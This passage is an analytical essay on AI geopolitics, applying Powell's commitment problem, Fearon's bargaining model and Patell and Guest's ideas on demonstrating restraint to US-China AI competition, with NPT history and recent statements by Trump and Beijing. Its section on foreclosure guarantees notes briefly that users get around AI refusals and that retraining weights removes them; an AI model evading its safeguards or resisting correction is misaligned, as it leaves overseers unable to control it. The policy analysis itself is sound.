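Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when they could negotiate. War destroys part of whatever they are fighting over, so there is always some division that would leave both better off. Powell shows that war can break out even when neither side misjudges anything, because a state that is growing stronger can't commit itself to a deal it will later want to change. This differs from a common explanation for war, which is that each side misjudges the other's strength or determination.

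Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it. The winner would take everything left. Today each state has a 50% chance of winning, so each could expect 40 a year from a war. If one state's chance is about to rise to 80%, it will soon be able to demand 64 a year, because it could then expect that much from fighting. The declining state would be left with 36, less than the 40 it could expect from attacking now, so it does better to attack if it cares enough about the long run.

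Both states would be better off if the rising state could commit to never taking more than 50. But once it can get 64 by fighting, it has no reason to settle for 50. It could compensate the other state in advance, but only with what it has today. Any compensation due after the shift in power would depend on its goodwill.

Whether war occurs depends on the size of the shift. If the rising state's chance of winning reached only 70%, it could demand 56 and the declining state would keep 44, so there would be no war. In general, the declining state attacks if the increase in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share that survives a war, exceeds the share that a war destroys.

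More openness doesn't solve this problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Inspections could similarly make war more likely if they showed China that an American project was about to succeed.

By this formula, nuclear powers should almost never fight a preventive war. If a war destroyed 90% of what they were fighting over, no shift in the odds would be large enough to justify one. But the formula assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could help a country find its opponent's warheads and submarines, which would make it easier to strike first without retaliation. If the United States could later win with almost no destruction, it could demand nearly everything. China might then prefer even a ruinous war today, with an expected value of 5, to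 being left with almost nothing.

It is unclear how often shifting power causes wars. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, accepts that the shift needed to cause a war may seem implausibly large, partly because a declining state can spend more on weapons. The strongest statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to change. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare".

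AI could be an exception if it advanced faster than countries could rearm. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish the first in 2031. Even modest changes to its nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A country with only two years' warning of a breakthrough couldn't restore the balance by rearming.

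### What the United States did after 1945

Leading states have sometimes persuaded weaker ones that they wouldn't exploit a sudden lead. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares the settlements that followed the major wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victorious state can dominate the others, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or build an order that they willingly support. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it won't dominate or abandon them.

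Ikenberry argues that Britain and the United States tried to bind themselves by joining institutions that restricted their own behaviour as well as everyone else's. Such institutions "limit the returns to power", so a country that loses a dispute doesn't have to fear that the winner will turn its advantage into permanent control. After 1945 the United States helped create the United Nations, new international financial institutions and NATO. It gave up some freedom of action, and in return other countries committed themselves to an order that suited the United States.

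Two conditions helped. First, the United States was so strong that it had a lot to offer, and the Europeans had good reason to want limits on its power. Second, most of the countries involved were democracies. Allies could follow American politics and try to influence it, and Ikenberry believes democracies find it harder to drop their commitments. In 1815, a proposed general security guarantee failed largely because autocracies couldn't bind themselves. Russia's policy, for example, depended on the eccentric personal views of its tsar.

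The best evidence for this theory is that the Western order survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. The allies had lost their common enemy and the American lead had grown, yet they didn't arm themselves against the United States. Another possible explanation is that the United States was too strong to resist. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Randall Schweller praises Ikenberry's book but doubts the role it gives to "binding institutions". Ikenberry acknowledges that the effect of institutions during the Cold War is hard to separate from that of a shared enemy.

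The example of 1945 applies much better to America's allies than to China. Roland (2003) notes in a review that Ikenberry believes the United States built two orders after the war, one that joined the industrial democracies together and one that contained the Soviet Union through the balance of power. China's position today is closer to the Soviet one. Ikenberry does argue that Western institutions reassured Moscow enough for it to accept a united Germany inside NATO. But Moscow still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it wasn't relying only on Western self-restraint.

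The United States also had practical reasons for restraint in 1945. It needed its allies' bases and markets, and it could expect its lead to shrink as Europe and Japan recovered. A country that expects to lose some of its power benefits from rules that will later protect it too. That incentive would be missing under the most alarming forecasts about AI, which describe a lead that would never shrink.

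### Restraint with a decisive strategic advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. They define this as the ability to get one's way across all areas of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A country with this advantage could "trample" others, meaning threaten their survival. Restraint means deciding not to trample them despite being able to.

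It isn't clear that AI could provide such an advantage over a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner would dominate completely and face no retaliation. Patell and Guest don't need this assumption, because a rival might attack if it merely believed the advantage was coming.

The proposals mostly concern the US government, although companies build the models. The government buys AI for military use, and its rivals may see little difference between it and the companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

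An American promise of restraint is hard to trust because the country's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine that would deter the United States now might also seem trivial if AI had made it vastly richer.

The other difficulty is the type shift problem, in which a peaceful government becomes aggressive. A new president might have different aims, or the same president might be tempted as domination came within reach. Suppose China would lose 100 units of value in a preventive war and 1,000 if it were trampled. It would rather wait if it thought the chance of being trampled was below 10%. If each American election had a 6% chance of producing an aggressive government, China could accept the risk over one election but not over two, because the combined risk would be almost 12%.

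Current American statements don't help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant only commercial success, but a nervous government in Beijing could easily read more into it.

### Four ways to make a promise costly

Anyone can promise restraint, so Patell and Guest look for ways to attach a loss to the promise. They consider four kinds of loss, which differ in when a state incurs them and whether it can avoid or recover them by keeping its word.

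| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The state never pays | A loss of reputation after breaking a public vow |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Building a base abroad to show that it will defend an ally |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Running that base every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | The state gets its payment back | A deposit held by another country |

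Sunk costs can help a state show that it is willing to fight, because a state that cares little about a dispute won't want to pay them. They don't help it show restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 100 in a war, and China will refrain from attacking only if the United States first spends 50 on something it has no use for. A peaceful American government would spend the 50 to avoid losing 100. An aggressive government that valued domination at 500 would spend it too, because doing so would prevent the war and let it dominate China later.

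Raising the price makes things worse, because a peaceful government would pay at most 100, the cost of the war it would avoid, while an aggressive one would pay up to 600. At a price of 150, only the aggressive government would pay for China to wait. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since a government owes them whether or not it keeps its promise.

Tying hands, by contrast, can work without revealing whether a government is peaceful, as long as breaking the promise would hurt even an aggressive government more than it would help. If domination is worth 500, a penalty of 501 is enough. But the damage to a country's reputation would probably be much smaller. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if they thought the country had benefited, and foreign governments can punish a country only while it still needs something from them. A dominant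 United States might still prefer being admired to being feared, but Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would be enough.

Reducible costs look more promising because the state loses something tangible if it breaks its word, whatever voters or allies think, but it is difficult to make the loss large enough.

### Making a breach impossible

The United States could try to remove its option to dominate other countries, instead of making domination less attractive. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build AI systems that can't design devastating new weapons, or systems that can but refuse to use that ability against another country's sovereignty, even if the government orders them to. The treaty-following agents described earlier are a similar idea.

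Developers don't yet know how to make such refusals reliable, since users keep finding ways around them. China would also have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that the United States wasn't hiding another system without them. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so a successful inspection would prove little about how the model would behave even a few days later.

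Even a perfectly obedient system could produce discoveries that others misuse. Suppose an AI refuses to work on weapons but invents a better sensor for studying the ocean. American engineers could use that sensor to hunt Chinese submarines without the AI's help. A guarantee that covered every such invention would also block much useful research.

AI systems also help build their successors, so a model would have to refuse to work on a new one that lacked the same limits. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the limits on, they would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Making the limits permanent would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

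Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. The United States already has locks that stop individuals from launching nuclear weapons without authorisation, but these don't restrict the government itself, as an active shield would have to. Both the United States and China would also have reasons to try to fool the shield about who had attacked first. A missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would only need to detect its location, which is simpler than identifying the attacker, but China would still worry about the rest of the American arsenal.

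### Putting up a bond

A reducible cost could be an escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. Let B be the value of this bond, G the gain from breaking the promise, and d the chance that the holder keeps or destroys the bond after a breach. The bond deters a breach only if dB is greater than G. For example, if the gain is domination, worth 500, and d is 50%, the bond must be worth more than 1,000.

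A state that becomes dominant has more to gain from breaking the agreement, and the bond's holder is less likely to collect. If better AI raised the value of domination to 2,000, the bond would have to exceed 4,000. If the United States also became so powerful that the holder had only a 10% chance of collecting, the bond would have to exceed 20,000. A bond of 1,200 that looked sufficient when both sides signed the agreement would then carry an expected loss of only 120.

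The parties would also have to decide when to return the bond. If they set a date, an aggressive government could wait until it got its money back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. If the host acted at the first sign of an attack on China, the United States would have to strike China and the host at the same time to save the chips.

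This is the most practical version of the idea, but it depends on how much of its computing power the United States keeps at home. If the chips at home were enough to dominate China, the government might accept losing the ones abroad. A financial bond has a similar weakness, because a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial after rapid economic growth. The bond could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. However, a government willing to destroy a rival country seems unlikely to be deterred by the loss of artefacts.

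The punishment could also be automatic. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a more painful punishment gives a rival more reason to trigger it with false evidence.

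False alarms also make it more expensive to keep a promise. Suppose the holder has a 50% chance of collecting the bond after a real breach and a 10% chance of wrongly collecting it when there was none. Breaking the promise then raises the chance of losing the bond by only 40 percentage points, so the bond must exceed 1,250 to deter a breach that would gain the government 500. A government that kept its promise would still expect to lose at least 125.

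Patell and Guest don't expect the United States to accept such arrangements today, and they aren't sure it should. They present the arrangements as ideas to explore in case the danger of preventive war becomes much greater.

### When a rival is unsure

China may not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes it much easier for the United States to demonstrate restraint, because the demonstration only has to reduce China's fear enough that China would not attack.

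In the earlier example, China would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of being trampled. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then trample China. The overall chance of being trampled is 15%, so China attacks. If American measures lowered the 60% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5% and China would wait. China would also need less reassurance if it expected the American lead to be temporary.

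Several modest measures might therefore be worth combining. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and give Congress more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. The details would matter. For example, a war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to an AI-run attack that was over in an hour. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that the United States would soon have them.

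The argument from uncertainty is sensible, but it helps least when the danger is greatest. If China became sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the first two figures would rise to 100%. The United States would then have to take measures that persuaded China its chance of being trampled was at most 10%, even though the American government could easily do it.

Patell and Guest's definition of restraint may also be too narrow to reassure China's leaders. It covers threats to a country's survival, but those leaders, like Saddam Hussein, might care just as much about the survival of their own government. A United States that left China's borders alone but used AI to turn its people against the Communist Party might see itself as restrained, while Beijing would feel under attack.

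Some Americans would object from the other side that their country shouldn't make concessions to its adversaries at all. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by preventing a very damaging war, even one it would probably win. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war. This is a good answer to the claim that any reassurance is weakness, but it is less convincing against the worry that a country able to bind itself will be pressed to accept more and more restrictions. China might start by asking for a promise not to attack and go on to demand that the United States stop defending Taiwan. Patell and Guest leave open how to confine such commitments to reasonable demands.

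### Before and after the lead

While the United States and China are close in AI capability, China can respond to a broken promise by speeding up its own projects or sabotaging American ones. Promises about inspections and training limits can be credible at this stage if each side can detect cheating in time to respond. The United States can also hand over things that would be hard to take back, such as copies of older models, which other countries would keep whatever the next president decided. A promise to share better models after a breakthrough would be much less convincing.

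A large but incomplete lead would leave some promises credible. The United States would still have good reasons not to attack a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and to keep its word to allies whose trade or support it needed. It would also have to consider how rivals might treat it if they later caught up.

If the United States had a true decisive advantage, those reasons would largely disappear. It might still sell medicines and software abroad for profit, but whether it kept a promise that went against its interests would depend on its leaders' character or on restrictions it had accepted earlier and could no longer remove. The type shift problem makes relying on the leaders' character unsafe, and nobody yet knows how to build restrictions of that kind.

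## Fear of being locked in

A restriction that nobody can remove makes a promise easier to believe but more frightening to make. Lock-in means fixing terms, rankings or controlling institutions so that they become very hard to change later. A government that accepts the case for limits on AI may still refuse to sign because it can't tell how the limits will suit it in twenty years.

### What could become permanent

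Different parties fear different kinds of lock-in, and a treaty could give good grounds for one fear and none for the others.

A country that depends on others may fear unfavourable terms that it can never renegotiate. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) explains how cooperation can weaken a country's outside option, meaning what it could fall back on if the agreement ended. Suppose Larch, the invented country without a frontier developer, gives up its AI programme in return for access to American models. Restarting the programme would cost Larch 2 in the first year but 10 a decade later, because its researchers would have moved abroad and its data centres would be obsolete. The United States could then demand concessions worth up to 8 more than before, and Larch would still do better to accept than to leave.

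Canadian opponents of the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States argued that Canadian industry would reorganise itself around the American market, and that the US government could then threaten to cancel the agreement whenever it wanted something. Later events partly supported them. In 2017 President Trump threatened to leave NAFTA, which had replaced the 1988 agreement, and Canada agreed to renegotiate. But by then Canada had had almost thirty years of easier trade, and it kept the dispute panels it had insisted on.

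In principle, the stronger country could pay the weaker one in advance for losing its fallback. Urpelainen finds that this fails when each government alone knows how vulnerable it is. A government that could easily restart its programme gains by claiming it couldn't, either to collect compensation or to avoid paying it. To judge whether Larch's fear is reasonable, an outsider would need to know how quickly Larch could restart its programme and whether anyone else would sell it models.

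A country that is behind but catching up may fear that a limit would freeze the ranking of states. India made this complaint about nuclear weapons, and Chinese state media now make a similar one about AI. Whether a limit would freeze the ranking depends on how it treats countries that start from different positions. Suppose the United States has ten million advanced chips and China has two million. A proportional cut that let each country use half its chips would preserve the American advantage of five to one, so China has reason to fear it. The United States has reason to fear a common ceiling of one million chips, which would leave the two countries level.

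The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed a ranking of navies by allowing Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese naval officers resented this, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Politicians who object to international government may fear a monitoring body that they can never remove. The rules for closing the body would show whether that fear is justified. If closing the inspectorate in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty required consensus, as the executive council's decisions do, China could keep inspectors in American data centres long after the United States had lost faith in them, and the United States could do the same to China. American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had held no stockpiles of banned weapons before the war, but the UN Security Council didn't close its weapons inspectorate for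 Iraq until June 2007, and Iraqi oil money paid for it in the meantime.

Smaller developers, such as Cohere, fear rules that entrench today's leading companies. This fear would be justified if compliance cost newcomers a much larger share of their income than it cost those companies, or if those companies wrote the rules.

Developers and their customers may also fear that limits will remain after the danger has passed. In 1999, American export rules meant to keep supercomputers from foreign armed forces applied to Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. The government was able to raise the limit within months because it needed no other country's consent. Changing a treaty limit might require the consent of a rival that preferred to keep it. This fear would be reasonable if models kept passing demanding safety tests and nobody had both the power and the incentive to relax the rules.

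### Bargaining first, enforcement second

The longer governments expect an agreement to last, the harder it may be for them to reach it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this in two stages. Two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each prefers a different one. In the first stage, each holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in and accepts the other deal. While they hold out, both go without the benefits of an agreement.

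In the second stage, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain by cheating until the other notices, after which neither cooperates again. A longer future makes the deal easier to enforce, as in Telser's account, but it also makes better terms worth more, so each state has more reason to hold out for them.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a limit on training. Each would gain an extra 20 per period from its own version of the deal, and each loses 50 for every period without any deal. If the deal will last two periods, the better terms are worth 40 in total. Waiting even one period would lose each side 50, so each does better to accept the other's version immediately. If the deal will last 20 periods, the better terms are worth 400. A side then gains by holding out if the other gives in after fewer than eight periods. If both hold out for eight periods,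 they lose 800 between them, twice what the better terms are worth.

Suppose either side could gain 150 once by cheating, and that being caught would end the deal from the next period. Under the two-period deal, a country with the less favourable terms would lose only 50 by cheating at the start, so it would cheat. Under the 20-period deal it would lose 950, so it would comply. The temptation returns as the end approaches, unless neither side knows exactly when the deal will end.

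Fearon's full model also allows for impatience. If neither side gives in at once, the average delay is

D ÷ (r × W),

where D is the yearly difference to each side between the better and the worse deal, W is what the two sides together would gain each year if each had its worse deal instead of none, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 6 a year to each side and the worse deal 5, so D is 1 and W is 10. With a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63%. If both sides were more patient and discounted the future by only 2%, the same formula gives an average delay of five years.

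The model also gives a stronger state a reason not to demand too much. A country keeps its word if

r × t ≤ ln[(a + c) ÷ (a − z)],

where t is how long it could cheat before the other side noticed, a is its yearly gain while cheating, c is the yearly cost of having no deal, and z is its own yearly share of the benefits. Suppose r is 10%, a is 1.5, c is 0.5, and the two countries divide benefits of 1 a year. With an equal split, each complies as long as the other would notice cheating within about 6.9 years. A country that gets only a tenth of the benefits complies only if the other would notice within about 3.6 years. A government that forces bad terms on its rival therefore needs better inspections to hold the rival to them.

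The assumption that only two deals are possible matters a great deal, because real negotiators can usually split the difference, and in some models with many possible deals the parties agree immediately. Fearon accepts this, but points out that long delays can still occur when neither side knows the other's true limit, because holding out is a way for a side to show that it can tolerate delay.

Delay is also riskier when several countries are negotiating, because the others can go ahead without the one that holds out. During talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the European single market, France and Germany pressured Britain by threatening to make their own arrangement. There is little pressure of this kind in AI, because an agreement that left out the United States or China would lack one of the two countries it most needs.

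### Hard bargaining over trade and arms

Trade negotiators often behave as Fearon's model predicts. In the Kennedy Round, worldwide tariff talks in the 1960s, they made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Until then each side could hope that the other would give in. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while they argued about farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard partly because they expected the result to bind them.

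The early nuclear arms race is a less obvious case. Fearon argues that the superpowers failed to reach agreements in the 1950s more because they disagreed over terms than because neither could check what the other was doing. He accepts that the difficulty of checking, which is the usual explanation, also mattered, and the Soviet Union did refuse inspections on its territory. But in June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that the United States shouldn't give up its bargaining power for little in return. He expected the Soviet Union to give up the race first, and thought a better settlement later would be worth the expense of continuing it.

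Satellites made the SALT I talks possible, and the hardest questions in the talks were how many defensive systems each side could keep, where it could put them and which missiles would count. Coe and Vaynman emphasise the satellites and Fearon emphasises the bargaining over terms, but both can be right, because better monitoring made a deal valuable enough for the two sides to bargain hard over it.

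Fearon also compares agreements by how long governments expect them to last. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement might last for generations, often drag on. Russia and Japan have argued over the Kuril Islands for decades and have lost trade and investment as a result. Central banks that want to steady a currency for a few weeks usually agree quickly. This pattern fits the theory, but the stakes may also explain it, since land and political power are harder to divide than a currency operation and people care about them more. Fearon calls these comparisons broad and accepts that governments' patience is very difficult to measure.

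Negotiators mostly begin serious talks when they already expect to be able to enforce a deal, so the time they spend arguing over terms doesn't show that cheating is a smaller obstacle overall. Where governments think a deal would be unenforceable, Fearon expects them to sign something vague or not to bargain at all. The announced dialogue between Washington and Beijing on AI could be an example. If so, their main problem for now may be verification, and the hardest bargaining over permanent terms has yet to begin.

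### An experiment on future power

How much people have at stake in the future is easier to control in a laboratory. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested an earlier model of Fearon's in which one side is about to grow stronger, which is the shifting-power problem that Powell describes. The experiment tests whether a longer future can make people reject a deal. It doesn't directly test the two-stage model, because the earlier model doesn't include waiting for better terms.

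Seventy-two students played in anonymous pairs for real money. In each period, player A proposed how to divide $1, and player B accepted or refused. A refusal cost each of them 20 cents and started a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in that period and every later one. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance afterwards, and both players knew this. After each period a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a 30% chance of another period for half the students and a 70% chance for the other half.

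When the game was likely to continue, B had good reason to fight at once. B could expect about $2.13 from fighting but only about $1.56 from accepting, even if A offered the whole dollar in the first period, because A's later offers would be poor. When the game was likely to end soon, the theory predicted that A would offer 73 cents and B would accept.

Each student played against all 11 others in the session, and then everyone played a second time. In the first run, students in the two groups refused the opening offer almost equally often. A difference appeared in the second run, when the students knew the game better.

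| Opening offers in the second run | Refused when another period had a 30% chance | Refused when another period had a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers was fairly weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction about 8% of the time. The difference for generous offers was much clearer. A longer future therefore seems to have made people refuse deals they might otherwise have taken.

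The theory did less well at predicting what people did. It predicted that B would always receive an acceptable offer when the game was likely to be short, but half the offers failed. One reason is that A offered too little, averaging 63 cents in the second run instead of 73. Tingley also had a separate group of students play before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who played after it refused offers about 9 percentage points more often, but the margin of error included no effect.

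Presidents have advisers, rivals at home and far more to lose than a student with a few dollars at stake. They may also understand the problem better, and Tingley's evidence suggests that this would make them more likely to refuse. Unlike player A, they can offer inspections or other assurances.

### The ranking frozen in 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what can happen when an agreement puts a ranking of states into law. It has two classes of member, and a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it qualified with just over two years to spare. India held its first test in 1974 and cannot qualify unless the members amend the treaty, which any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block.

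India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objected that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while requiring all other members to go without them. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". The treaty did treat countries unequally, but India also had a military reason to stay out. It had lost a border war to China two years before China's first nuclear test, and it might have rejected even an equal treaty that left it without a deterrent.

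The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have unlimited duration, but Italy, West Germany and others were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever on terms they couldn't revisit. They compromised on a term of 25 years from 1970, after which the treaty's members would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

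When members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995, the recognised nuclear powers and their allies wanted to extend it indefinitely. Indonesia and several other countries proposed further 25-year terms, which would have let members without nuclear weapons keep asking for disarmament in return for each renewal. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the members without nuclear weapons got a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, a set of disarmament principles that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

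The results of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 support much of the fear that an agreement can lock in a ranking of states. Countries finished negotiating the nuclear test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons and the same legal status, and the other members gave up their best opportunity to demand more.

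However, a country could dislike the ranking and still gain from the treaty. Egypt would prefer that nobody had nuclear weapons, but it is safer if most of its neighbours don't have them. The United States and Russia have dismantled many thousands of warheads since 1995, although the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to this than the conference did. The ranking never bound countries that refused to join the treaty. India built nuclear weapons, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on civil nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty system.

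An AI treaty could repeat the problem by giving special rights to countries that had frontier developers on a certain date. It could instead give those rights to any country that meets set conditions, such as proving that its laboratories can control and protect their models. The leading countries would probably find the conditions easier to meet at first, but other countries could still qualify later.

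### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump's main stated reason for refusing a slowdown is to keep the American lead. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters that he wanted the United States to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI, Says He Doesn't Want to* (2026). He accepted that some rules might be necessary but didn't propose any.

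In November he added an objection to international control, telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports. He also said AI had some bad elements and needed careful management.

Fear of lock-in is only part of the opposition to binding limits. A government mainly worried about a permanent international body might accept a one-year limit that the two countries checked themselves, but one mainly worried about coming second would refuse even that if it thought it could lose the lead within a year. Trump's repeated emphasis on winning suggests that he worries more about coming second, so a promise that the limits would be temporary might not change his mind.

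Beijing responded less directly to Amodei. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. In Xinhua's report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he neither accepted nor explicitly rejected a slower pace. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks, so the government wasn't denying the risks.

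The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In response to American accusations that Chinese developers had copied capabilities from American models, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

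The complaint has some substance, although Beijing has an interest in describing any restriction as containment. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on the pace of development and the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. If both countries slowed down but only China had trouble buying chips, the slowdown could preserve the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research group, asked what cooperation on safety would look like for China while Washington was limiting the country's computing power.

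Amodei could reply that chip controls make a slowdown possible, since he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. That explains why Washington would want the controls, but it gives Beijing no reason to accept them. Beijing might accept them if Washington offered to relax some as China allowed more inspections. Washington would then have to worry that China would use the new chips to overtake it. As Lee points out, each country wants to make sure the other can't cut it off from essential technology.

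### Whether safety rules protect today's leaders

Some of the strongest opposition to a slowdown comes from people who think the leading companies would profit from it. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect companies with an early lead from newer rivals. Trump made almost the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and dismissed their warnings as a hoax.

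Rules could have either effect, depending on what they require. Suppose every developer must pay $20 million a year for an audit. This is 0.05% of Alder's turnover of $40 billion, but 20% of a newcomer's turnover of $100 million. Alder might therefore welcome the audit.

A ceiling on training compute, by contrast, stops Alder first and gives the newcomer time to catch up. But Alder would still have its existing customers and could save billions on training while still selling its current models. A long pause could therefore make the leading companies more profitable even as their technical lead shrank.

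Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as California did by placing the main duties of SB 53 on the largest ones. Public funding for audits would also help. The best evidence of harm would be a fall in the number of new developers after the rules took effect, especially if investors blamed the cost of compliance. Collecting this evidence will take years because the main American laws are recent.

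Sacks also suspects the companies of wanting to slow down because they could face huge lawsuits if their models helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack. He may be right, but that motive would make their support for safety more believable, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one even if it doesn't care about anyone else.

Commercial motives are just as easy to find among those who want to go faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the American military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. Jensen Huang, who has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells most AI chips. This doesn't show that they were wrong about China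 or the risks. But if profit is a reason to distrust Amodei's argument for a slowdown, it is just as good a reason to distrust their arguments for a race.

### What the winner could lock in without an agreement

Refusing to sign a treaty doesn't preserve a country's options if a rival then wins the race. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could set terms for everyone else indefinitely, choose who had access to the technology and face no inspections. A treaty that left China in second place would at least give it a share of the benefits and a say in the rules. Trump's slogan also implies that the loser of a race would have little to bargain with.

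Many Americans fear this kind of lock-in from China. Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party seeks control of the most critical technologies. The testimony described a strategy called "dual circulation", which aims to make China independent of foreign supplies while making the rest of the world depend on Chinese ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But Chinese officials accuse the United States of much the same aim, so each government has reasons to fear what the other would do if it won.

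Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 100. A race between the United States and China would give all of it to the winner, except for a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both governments believe that, without a catastrophe, the United States has a 70% chance of winning, it can expect 63 from racing and China can expect 27. Any agreement that gives the United States between 63 and 73, and China the rest, is better for both than racing. China would therefore be better off accepting a share of 30 than racing, even if that share could never grow.

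No such agreement exists if both sides are too confident. If China thinks its own chance of winning is 50%, it expects 45 from a race and won't accept less. The United States still wants at least 63, so together they want at least 108 when there is only 100 to divide.

The argument also depends on the winner's lead being permanent. Suppose the loser of a race would recover enough to end up with 30, leaving the winner with 70. With the original odds, China could then expect about 38 from racing, which is more than a permanent share of 30. A government that expects the lead to change several times over a long contest therefore has reason to prefer the race to a treaty that fixes its place. Unless it is confident of winning, a government has much less reason to object to permanent terms if it believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate forever.

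## How an agreement ends or changes

A government that fears permanent terms can insist on a way out before it signs. Companies rarely need one for a voluntary pledge because they can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A state that has ratified a treaty stays bound until the treaty or the general law of treaties releases it. That can happen in several ways:

- Withdrawal, which lawyers also call denunciation, is one party's decision to leave. The others normally stay bound to each other, but a treaty with only two parties ends.
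- Expiry ends the agreement for everyone on a date fixed in advance, unless the parties extend it.
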